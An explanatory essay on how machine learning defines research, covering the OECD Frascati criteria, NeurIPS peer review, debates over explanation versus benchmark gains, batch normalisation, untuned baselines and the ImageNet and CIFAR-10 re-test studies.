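# What counts as research in machine learning, and who counts as a researcher

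## What the dispute is about, and how a machine-learning paper gets published

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its practitioners prove theorems, run experiments, compete on shared tests and build products, and they have never agreed on which of these activities is research. The disagreement became public after OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. GPT-3 was a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. The award upset many researchers because they did not consider the paper research, according to *Working in research vs. working in production*, a career-advice chapter written in about 2021. The chapter defines research as answering fundamental questions and production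 as creating or improving a product, but calls these definitions "handwavy at best".

In a hypothetical case, a team at a company changes how it trains a language model, and the model's score on a standard test rises from 71 to 73. Nobody on the team knows why, but the company puts the improved model into its product. Whether the team did research depends on how research is defined, and there is at least one official definition to start from.

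### The official definition

Governments measure how much their countries spend on research and development (R&D), and many give tax relief for it, so they need a rule for what to include. They usually take it from the Frascati Manual, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) first published in 1963. The current edition, *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for existing knowledge. To count as R&D, an activity must meet all five of the manual's criteria.

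| Criterion | What the OECD requires | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Findings new to the business and not already in use in its industry; copying and reverse engineering do not count | Passes if nobody else in the industry already trains models this way |
| Creative | Original ideas or hypotheses that are not obvious; routine changes to a product do not count | Depends on whether the team had an idea about training or tried settings until one scored higher |
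| Uncertain | At the outset nobody can fix the result, the cost or the time precisely | Passes if the team could not tell beforehand whether the score would rise |
| Systematic | A plan, a budget, and records of the process and the outcome | Passes if the team planned its training runs and logged them |
| Transferable or reproducible | Other researchers can use the knowledge and repeat the result; a company may keep it secret but must record it for its own researchers | Passes if colleagues can repeat the training and get the same gain |

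None of the five criteria requires an explanation or a publication. A project whose hypothesis fails can also qualify, since a recorded failure adds to knowledge. Selling a product does not help a project qualify, because the OECD wants to measure new knowledge, not the better product that comes of it.

Creativity is the weak point of the case. The closest example in the manual is a factory that adjusts the settings of its automatic welding equipment for the greatest speed and efficiency, which the OECD does not count as R&D. A team that adjusts the settings of a training program until the score goes up looks much like that factory, except that the factory has finished its design and is starting production, while the team is still trying to improve the product itself.

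The rules on software are stricter than the general ones. A software project counts only if completing it depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. New or more efficient algorithms based on new techniques qualify, but business applications built with known methods do not. Tailoring a product to a particular use does not qualify either, unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the underlying program. The team in the case established whether the change helps but did not investigate why, and the rule does not settle which of these uncertainties matters.

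R&D that passes these tests falls into three types. *Basic research* is work done to gain new knowledge with no particular use in view, such as the search for alternative methods of computation like quantum computing. *Applied research* is original work done to gain new knowledge for a specific practical aim, such as developing a new programming language, one of the OECD's examples. *Experimental development* is systematic work that uses existing knowledge, and produces some more, to make or improve products and processes, such as substantially improving an operating system. The team had a product in view from the start, which rules out basic research, and set out to improve something that already existed, which points to experimental development.

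Statisticians at the OECD have since reached much the same conclusion about machine learning in general. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a consultation draft whose final version appeared in June 2025, goes through a machine-learning project stage by stage. Practitioners may call the design and training of a model "research", but the draft classes it in most cases as "at best an element of experimental development", unless a separate project exists solely to study the model's features. Maintenance after launch almost never counts as R&D.

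The same draft also contains a more generous example, which the Australian government wrote to guide companies that claim tax relief. An imaginary firm trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. It tests the accuracy of different combinations of variables and concludes that these trials are R&D. Unlike the welding factory, this firm started from a hypothesis, experts could not have predicted which combination would work, and it kept records leading to a conclusion. By that standard, the language-model team's score of 73 came from experimental development if the team was testing an idea, and from ordinary engineering if it was only adjusting settings.

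Companies do not always want to separate research from other work on their products. Amazon told the US financial regulator that it researches, designs, develops and maintains its products at the same time, and that any split of the costs between these activities "would be imprecise".

### Understanding and use

One can place the three types on a single line, with fundamental work at one end and applied work at the other, so that any step toward use is a step away from understanding. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes (1997) traced this picture to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American war research and whose 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* shaped science policy for decades. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that mixing in practical aims would drive it out.

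Stokes replaced the single line from fundamental to applied research with two independent questions: whether the researcher wants fundamental understanding, and whether the researcher has a use in mind. The physicist Niels Bohr, working toward a model of the atom, wanted understanding and had no immediate use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted electric lighting and did not pursue the theory behind it. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and use. He studied microbes at the most fundamental level in order to deal with spoiled milk and wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. Stokes pointed out in a talk, *Completing the Bush Model*, that Pasteur would have to be placed at both ends of a single line. Fundamental and applied research are therefore not opposites, and showing that a piece of work is useful does not show that it isn't fundamental.

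Some work has neither aim. Stokes did not name that quadrant, but he insisted that it was not empty and gave the example of the systematic records of markings and species behind a field guide to birds. He did not rank the four quadrants. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, complained that later writers had treated Pasteur's quadrant as the place where every researcher should be, which Stokes never proposed.

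The language-model team belongs with Edison. Stokes described a rather similar case. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an effect he couldn't explain, wrote it in his notebook and went on with the light bulb. Had he pursued it, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of the electron. But an unexplained result in a product can also lead to basic research. Irving Langmuir won his Nobel Prize for working out surface physics that scientists had first encountered in General Electric's electronic components, and his work also gave the company valuable patents. If somebody later investigates why the two points appeared, that work may be basic research even though the team's was not.

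### Benchmark, baseline and ablation

The standard test in the case is a *benchmark*, which is a fixed task, dataset and score that researchers use to compare methods. Suppose it consists of 1,000 questions and the score is the percentage that the model answers correctly. The gain from 71 to 73 is then 20 more correct answers. The model trained in the old way is the *baseline*, the existing method against which the team compares the new one. If the team gave the new model more data or computing time than the baseline, those extra resources might account for all 20 answers, rather than the change in training.

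An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Suppose the team had changed both the order in which the model reads its training texts and the size of the corrections it makes after errors. They could train one model with only the new order and another with only the new corrections. If the first scores 73 and the second 71, the order of the texts produced the gain. That is useful to know, but the team would still not know why the order matters.

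### From submission to proceedings

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors often post a paper on arXiv, a public online archive, before or instead of submitting it to a conference. A paper posted this way is called a *preprint*. arXiv does not put papers through peer review, in which other researchers judge a work before publication. Conference rules differ and change from year to year, so this section uses the NeurIPS 2026 rules as an example.

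Suppose the team writes up its result for NeurIPS. *Call For Papers 2026* invites "new and original research" and welcomes close analysis of existing methods that brings new insight. The team must choose a track. The *main track* takes ordinary research papers, another takes datasets and evaluations, and another takes position papers, which argue for an opinion. By 6 May the team must upload a paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices, with nothing that identifies the authors. For the main track, the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) also requires them to pick a *contribution type* (general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results), so that reviewers know what kind of work they are judging. A preprint on arXiv does not disqualify the paper, but breaking the anonymity rules can lead to *desk rejection*, a refusal by the organisers without full review.

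The organisers then assign reviewers, who are researchers in the field and have said which papers they would like to read. Some are *reciprocal reviewers*, qualified authors of other submissions who must review in return. Reviewers do not know who wrote the paper and are told not to search for it online. Each writes an assessment, grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their own confidence, where the lowest rating, 1, means an "educated guess".

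An *area chair*, a more senior researcher, reads the paper and its reviews and writes a first summary of what the authors would need to answer. The area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS lists a missing baseline among the faults serious enough to decide whether a paper is accepted. Its organisers also ask area chairs to encourage risk, since a new approach often cannot match the best existing scores at first.

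NeurIPS authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had five days to prepare a reply before discussion opened. They could report a new ablation in the reply but could not revise the paper, and the decision was still based on the original submission. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discussed the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continued without the authors for another week. Area chairs do not simply average the scores, and they can overrule unanimous reviewers, but they must then write a justification as thorough as a full review. They settle their recommendations with a senior area chair, who compares standards across papers, and the program chairs oversee the whole process.

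Authors learned the outcome on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline. If a paper is accepted, its authors revise it in response to the reviews, and at least one of them must attend the conference in December to present it. The conference then publishes the paper in its *proceedings*, the collection of accepted papers, and makes the reviews public. For the 2025 main track, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances out of 21,575 valid submissions, an *acceptance rate* of 24.52 per cent. Such rates depend on how withdrawn papers are counted.

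### Four views of research

People in the field give four main answers to the question of what makes work research:

1. It explains why a method works or fails.
2. It improves a measured result, usually a benchmark score against a baseline.
3. It builds something that works.
4. Peers have accepted it, normally through the kind of review just described.

These answers lead to different conclusions about the invented case. The team has a higher score and a working product but no explanation, and its peers will not judge the work unless the team submits a paper.

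The dispute has practical consequences. If acceptance makes work research, it matters a great deal whether reviewers can recognise good papers, and whether conferences that receive tens of thousands of submissions should limit who may submit. Employers who hire "researchers" need to know what kind of work the title implies. AI systems that run experiments and write papers raise a difficulty that the OECD did not anticipate in its definitions. Under its 2015 manual, creativity involves a human contribution, so every R&D project needs a researcher. In its 2025 draft, the OECD warns that automation may turn much of machine-learning development into routine work that no longer counts as R&D.

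## The view that research must explain why a method works

On the first of the four views, research starts with a working program or a higher score, but the researcher must still find out why the method works. Pat Langley argued for this view in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (1988), an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*. He wrote that a learning program that runs is "necessary but not sufficient", and that researchers should also try to establish when it performs well and why.

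Most learning algorithms were too complex for mathematical analysis, so Langley expected experiments to show why they worked. He thought experiments were "worthwhile only to the extent that they illuminate the nature of learning mechanisms". By an experiment he meant a series of runs in which the researcher changes one thing, such as the amount of noise in the data, and measures the effect on performance. He also wanted researchers to compare scores with a floor and, where possible, a ceiling. If 90 per cent of the examples belong to one class, a program that always names that class scores 90 per cent, so a learner that scores 91 has achieved little. If 30 per cent of the examples carry the wrong label, a learner that scores 69 per cent is close to the best possible. He also recommended ablations, which he called "lesions".

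In the 1997 conference paper *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, Langley complained that his colleagues had come to concentrate on simple classification and simple reactive behaviour, and had lost touch with AI's original goal of building complete intelligent agents. His complaint was more about what they studied than about whether they explained it.

Twenty years later, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, criticized the lack of explanation much more harshly. He and Ben Recht had won the 2017 test-of-time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), and he said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the dispute, he meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly.

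Alchemists made useful discoveries, but they also thought they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi worried that a field without explanations cannot tell its discoveries from its errors. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as content with alchemy for photo-sharing services, but he thought AI had become too important to society to be developed so carelessly. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed ablations and basic sanity tests on the results, remedies that Langley would have recognised.

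### Four faults

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt turned the general complaint into four specific ones. They took many examples from their own papers and those of established researchers they admired, to avoid singling out students.

Lipton and Steinhardt argued that authors present speculation as explanation. Steinhardt himself had once written that a large number of irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to fool a model, without running an experiment to measure the effect. They also argued that authors fail to identify where their gains come from. When authors change several things at once and skip the ablation, readers believe that every change is necessary when perhaps only one helped. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is a series of language-model designs whose published gains actually came from better tuning.

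The third fault they identify is "mathiness", or mathematics that impresses without clarifying. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, contains a theorem about convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global minimum. Training neural networks is a non-convex problem, so the theorem had little to do with Adam's main use. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, although Adam still worked. Lipton recalled that when he was a new PhD student, an experienced colleague told him to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth.

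The last fault is misleading language. Researchers called the task of answering questions about news articles "reading comprehension". Another group examined one such dataset and found that a model could answer 73 per cent of the questions from a single sentence. Only 2 per cent required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Simple models also did better on the task than elaborate ones.

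Lipton and Steinhardt advised authors to ask what worked and why, not just how well. An ablation or a careful analysis of a model's errors can provide this insight, so they did not require a theory. They suggested that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. Suppose one paper reports a simple idea that improves performance and two ideas that failed. A second paper that combines all three ideas and reports the same improvement, without an ablation, looks like more work but took less.

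### Batch normalisation

Lipton and Steinhardt's leading example of speculation was the explanation of batch normalisation, a technique that *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced to speed up the training of neural networks. A neural network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. During training, a program runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures its error (the *loss*) and adjusts the layers to reduce it before taking the next batch.

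Batch normalisation adds a step inside the network. For each number that a layer receives, the step collects the values from all examples in the batch and rescales them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

z = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γz + β

Here x is the original value, μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four examples give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, so the step turns the values into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all four values later rise by 100, the results stay the same. The network learns γ and β during training, which lets it stretch and shift the rescaled values, or restore the original ones if that works best.

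Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation to one of the best image classifiers of the time and reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. They argued that every adjustment to an early layer changes the inputs of the later ones, which must then keep adapting. They called this *internal covariate shift* and claimed that batch normalisation helps by reducing it. As Lipton and Steinhardt pointed out, Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the shift, yet other researchers later repeated the explanation, calling it well known.

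Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the 2015 explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of an image classifier: a plain one, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation and random noise added right after each normalisation step. The noise had a different mean and variance at every training step, so it brought back the instability that batch normalisation was supposed to remove. If the 2015 explanation were right, the noisy version should have lost its advantage. It did almost as well as the batch-normalised version without noise and much better than the plain network, although its layers received less stable inputs than the plain network's did. Without noise, test accuracy was 83 per cent with batch normalisation and 80 per cent without it. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from learning at all.

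A defender of the 2015 explanation could reply that it never depended on a stable mean and variance. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a broader definition of the shift. They calculated how training would adjust a layer before and after all earlier layers were adjusted, and used the difference as their measure. Networks with batch normalisation often showed a larger difference than networks without it, but still trained better.

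Santurkar and colleagues' own explanation concerns the loss, which can be pictured as a landscape where training looks for low ground by stepping in the direction of steepest descent. In a plain network the slope can change abruptly, so a long step may end somewhere unexpected. Batch normalisation smooths the landscape, so training can safely take longer steps. They measured this effect and proved a version of it for a single added normalisation step. They also tried three other ways of rescaling that don't guarantee stable inputs, and these smoothed the landscape and sped up training about as well. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) is more cautious. It does not deny that the shift exists, but suggests that the technique's success can be explained without it, and notes that such a vague idea is hard to disprove.

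None of this made batch normalization less useful. If research required a correct explanation, the 2015 paper would not have been research, which is hard to accept for one of the most useful papers of its decade. The view is more plausible if it requires only a testable explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy only half met that standard, because others had to make their idea precise before testing it. Santurkar and colleagues fully met it without trying to improve any score.

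### Gains that disappeared

An explanation of why a new method is better is useful only if the method is better. Every method has settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the model, and they naturally spend more time tuning these for their own method than for the older methods they compare it with. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups checked whether published improvements were real, mostly by tuning the older methods as carefully as the new ones.

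Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three language model designs, the oldest of which was the LSTM, from 1997. They fixed the size of the models and used an automatic tuner to choose the settings for each design, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. They scored the models by perplexity, for which lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. The table gives results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million adjustable parameters.

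| Design | Best earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, and the LSTM, the oldest, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be luck, so the LSTM's lead over the automated design is real but small. The LSTM also did best on a second collection of text and nearly tied with the highway network on a third. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it well.

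In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, for instance so that users can search for pictures like a given one. Papers in this area often reported that a new method had more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 methods on three image collections, using the same underlying network throughout, tuning each method on data separate from the final test, and averaging ten runs. On one collection, the contrastive loss ranked a correct match first 68.1 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any of the newer methods. On the other two, the best newer methods led by about three or four points, which was far less progress than the papers had claimed.

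Musgrave and colleagues also worked out where the claimed gains had come from. Some authors combined their new method with a better underlying network than the baseline had. Many tuned their settings on the test data. Most copied the baseline's poor scores from earlier papers instead of running it again, and some of those scores seem to go back to a 2016 implementation that used only a small part of the available information. A number of the papers gave theoretical reasons for their gains, and Musgrave and colleagues concluded that if there was no gain, the reason given for it must be wrong too.

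In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the same algorithm can also give very different results from one run or implementation to the next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's chance events. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the difference between the group averages was statistically significant. A researcher who had called the groups "old method" and "new method" could have published an improvement. They also tested three published implementations of that algorithm and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Reinforcement learning therefore needs repeated runs and statistical tests, which Langley thought in 1988 that machine learning could mostly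 do without, since the experimenter controls everything.

Henderson and colleagues showed how a false gain could arise but did not overturn any particular claim. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes that study and more recent cases of faulty baselines. In 2024 the inventors of a new algorithm for training language models reported that it beat the usual one, but another researcher, Jordan, found that they had tuned the usual one badly. Jordan published this only on Twitter, explaining that the research community would not value a paper about it. *Position* also cites a 2025 post by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that incorrect baseline scores cast doubt on recent claims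 about reinforcement learning for language models.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, replied to Rahimi's speech almost at once. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the word "alchemy" insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods, and even new tricks, is another important goal. He argued that inventions have usually come before the theory, as telescopes came before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. Theorists prefer simple problems, he said, and take up a complicated one only when it has become practically important. He therefore compared criticising machine learning for its lack of theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later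 helped to found thermodynamics.

He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to find a good solution. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods they could prove theorems about, even though neural networks already worked well in many situations. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light despite knowing they were lost somewhere else.

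LeCun's historical examples show that an inventor need not wait for a theory. Batch normalisation is another example, and a better one than he could have known at the time. But his list contains only inventions that worked. Lipton and Steinhardt mention the case of "N-rays", a whole line of research that scientists built up after the discovery of X-rays, even though N-rays turned out not to exist.

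It also matters how easily people can see that something works. Anyone who looks through a telescope can tell. Ciphers are a much harder case for LeCun, because a bad cipher looks just like a good one until somebody breaks it. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, whose author teaches cryptography, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and other theorists to alchemy. Batch normalisation resembled the telescope, because everyone who used it saw training speed up. The supposed advances in metric learning were more like the cipher. LeCun defended methods that "empirically work better", but nobody had checked properly whether these did.

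LeCun's story about neural networks is a strong argument against demanding theorems. However, Langley, Lipton and Steinhardt asked mainly for experiments, and so did Rahimi in 2018. A researcher in the 1990s could have run ablations on a neural network without proving anything about it. LeCun's reply leaves only the objection that such experiments can take too much money or time. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that a breakthrough image classifier from 2012 combined several techniques without ablations, and that some of these later proved unnecessary. They say the experiments were so expensive and the result so important that waiting for ablations was perhaps not worthwhile, but that in many cases the extra work takes only a few days. That is less true of the largest language models, where a single training run can take weeks or months.

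### A track for refutations

If explanations and reported gains are often wrong, researchers need to correct them, but conferences offer little reward for doing so. Some critiques do succeed. The study of batch normalisation by Santurkar and colleagues appeared at NIPS, and a paper by Agarwal and colleagues won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues regard these as exceptions and propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open a separate track for "Refutations and Critiques".

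Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences accept flawed papers and sometimes give them prizes. A paper on data privacy won an award at ICML in 2022, and Carlini and colleagues replied that its method was no better than a simple baseline and that its proof assumed more than it proved. A journal can retract such a paper or attach a correction, but the large conferences generally have no editors with that power and leave the decision to the authors. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect better reviewing to solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks, while demonstrating a deep flaw often takes much longer. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where nobody reviews their claims and the better-known side may win. Even a critique in *Distill*, a respected online journal, received only 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it criticised.

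They want a separate track because main-track reviewers may have no interest in the criticised paper, or may have ties to its authors. They also want those authors to have a chance to respond, and the conference to link the critique to the original. The proposal covers critiques of a paper's assumptions as well as failed attempts to repeat its results. For example, several well-known papers predicted that AI models would rapidly get worse as they learned from the output of earlier models. The experiments were sound, but they relied on the assumption that each new model would learn only from the output of the latest one. The decline mostly disappeared when other researchers mixed in real data.

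To address the fear that such a track would attract hostile or petty submissions, Schaeffer and colleagues would accept only critiques that are rigorous, constructive and about something important. Refutations can also be wrong, and in one of their own examples, researchers who had attacked a method for protecting image classifiers later found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. The case for the track rests largely on examples, partly because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, there is little systematic evidence about critiques of published papers. The examples show that serious errors reach prominent venues, but not how common they are or whether a new track would correct them, so the trial they suggest seems the right way to start. NeurIPS has since made negative results one of its contribution types, though within the main track.

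### The verdict on the language-model team

On this view, the team that raised its score from 71 to 73 has not yet done research, because nobody knows why the score went up. The new training method may not even be better. On a fresh set of 1,000 similar questions, either model's score would typically move by about 1.4 points by chance. Both models answered the same questions, which removes some of that chance variation from the comparison, but retraining either model from a different random start could also change its score. The team should repeat both kinds of training several times and tune the old method as carefully as the new one.

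If the gain survives, an ablation would let the team answer Lipton and Steinhardt's "what worked?" but not yet their "why?". To answer "why?", the team would have to propose a reason and look for a case where it predicts something different, as Santurkar and colleagues did with their noise. The work would then count as research even if the proposed reason turned out to be false. It would also count if the two-point gain disappeared when the team tuned the baseline, provided the team showed what had caused it, although the company would then have no improvement to put into its product.

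## The view that research is measured progress on shared tests

The language-model team cannot explain its two-point gain. On the second view, it doesn't have to, as long as others can check the gain on a test they also use.

### The common task method

In the *common task method*, organisers set up such a test by choosing a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and collecting examples with the correct answers. They publish most of these as a *training set*, which competitors may use however they like. They hold back the rest as a *test set*, run every entry on it and rank the entries by an agreed score, usually the percentage of correct answers.

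The organisers hide the test set because a program could otherwise memorise it. A program that stored the test photographs with their labels would score 100 per cent and be useless on any other photograph. But many organisers publish the test set too and trust researchers not to train on it.

### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Until the 1980s the main American funder of AI, the military research agency DARPA, gave large grants to a few universities and asked for little in return. Researchers demonstrated their programs on small artificial problems. One researcher, interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of language-processing research, recalled that the performance metric then was "Oh my God it does that?" In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI based partly on 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson add that some DARPA managers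 lacked the expertise to judge the work and instead watched the speakers for signs of nervousness.

Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

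Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first competition in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. A year later, with five more teams invited, the statistical model beat the rules decisively. The competition scored systems by counting correct words, a crude measure that ignored grammar and meaning, but the results settled a question that years of argument had not.

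Other areas soon copied the idea. David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online as the UCI repository, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Ben Recht. Researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in 1993. The best-known competition, held every year from 2010 to 2017, used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won it with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. AlexNet had almost the same design as a network LeCun built in 1989, but its inventors made it far larger, with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, and trained it on graphics chips.

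### Why it worked

Early AI researchers disagreed about whether intelligence was logic, a simulation of the brain or something else, and had no way to settle the question. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks let the field grow without an answer. A newcomer with a better score deserved attention, whatever theory the work was based on. Funders could see what they were paying for, and researchers knew what to work on.

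The statistician David Donoho is the method's most enthusiastic defender. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the speed of recent progress to three practices that researchers now combine: sharing data, sharing code that others can run at once, and competing on public challenges. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can hear of a new experiment, rerun it within minutes, change something and post a better score, which others then try to beat.

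According to Donoho, progress slows if shared data, shared code or a shared challenge is missing. Entrants in the million-dollar Netflix competition had shared data and a score, but they generally did not share code, so others could not build on their work. Much clinical research has no shared data because patients' records are private. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge have no single number to improve, and fewer people bother to rerun their work.

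Donoho thinks these practices matter more than neural networks, and that other methods would have improved in much the same way if companies had invested as heavily in them. Nobody can test that, but he points out that competitions had already driven large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech before neural networks took over. He admits that random tweaks can win a close competition by luck. In his account, a win becomes knowledge only when other researchers examine the method and build on it.

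Recht, who shared the 2017 award with Rahimi, wrote a commentary on Donoho's essay. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of machine learning as "a massively parallel genetic algorithm". Thousands of researchers try small variations, and others then vary the ones that score best. Recht added that this process ignores any goal that researchers cannot approach in small measurable steps.

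Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks and asks why they worked anyway. His book on the question, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), is summarised in his essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended keeping test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet and used them repeatedly.

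### The rebuilt test sets

Suppose thousands of researchers keep whichever changes raise the score on the same test photographs. Some of those changes will help only with those photographs. After ten years, even if nobody had cheated, the scores could be high while most of the gains failed to carry over to new photographs.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. They took new images from the same sources as the old ones and followed the original labelling instructions. Two graduate students among the authors labelled the new CIFAR-10 images, as students had for the original. For ImageNet, the team hired online workers, as its creators had. The team then ran models spanning about a decade on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and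 10,000 new ImageNet images.

Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the best model's drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, as these examples show.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
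|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the much larger pools of possible images that they represent. If L is a model's error rate, then

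L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

The first bracket is the effect of reusing the old test set, which makes the model's error rate lower on those images than on the pool they came from. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two pools. The third is random variation in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, this rarely exceeds one percentage point, so it cannot explain the drop.

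If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because their inventors had years of earlier scores to learn from. They lost less than the older ones. On CIFAR-10, the relation between the two accuracies was close to

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

A model that scored 90 per cent on the old test would therefore score about 79 on the new one, and a model that scored 95 would score about 88. A five-point lead would grow to more than eight points. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11, so leads grew only slightly.

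That leaves the difficulty of the images. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues asked at least ten workers per photograph whether it showed a given object, then assembled three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they chose the photographs workers picked most often, 3.2 points lower when they chose less strictly, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the photographs to the original ones in how often workers picked them. The same models' average accuracy could thus differ by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photographs the organisers used.

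An absolute score therefore depends as much on the photographs as on the model. Comparing two models is more reliable, because harder photographs lower both scores. But a comparison still cannot show which of two almost equal models is better. On the new photographs, the model ranked first on ImageNet fell to third, and the one ranked fourth rose to first. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that reuse of the test accounted for a drop of about the same number of points in every model's score, which would leave the order unchanged.

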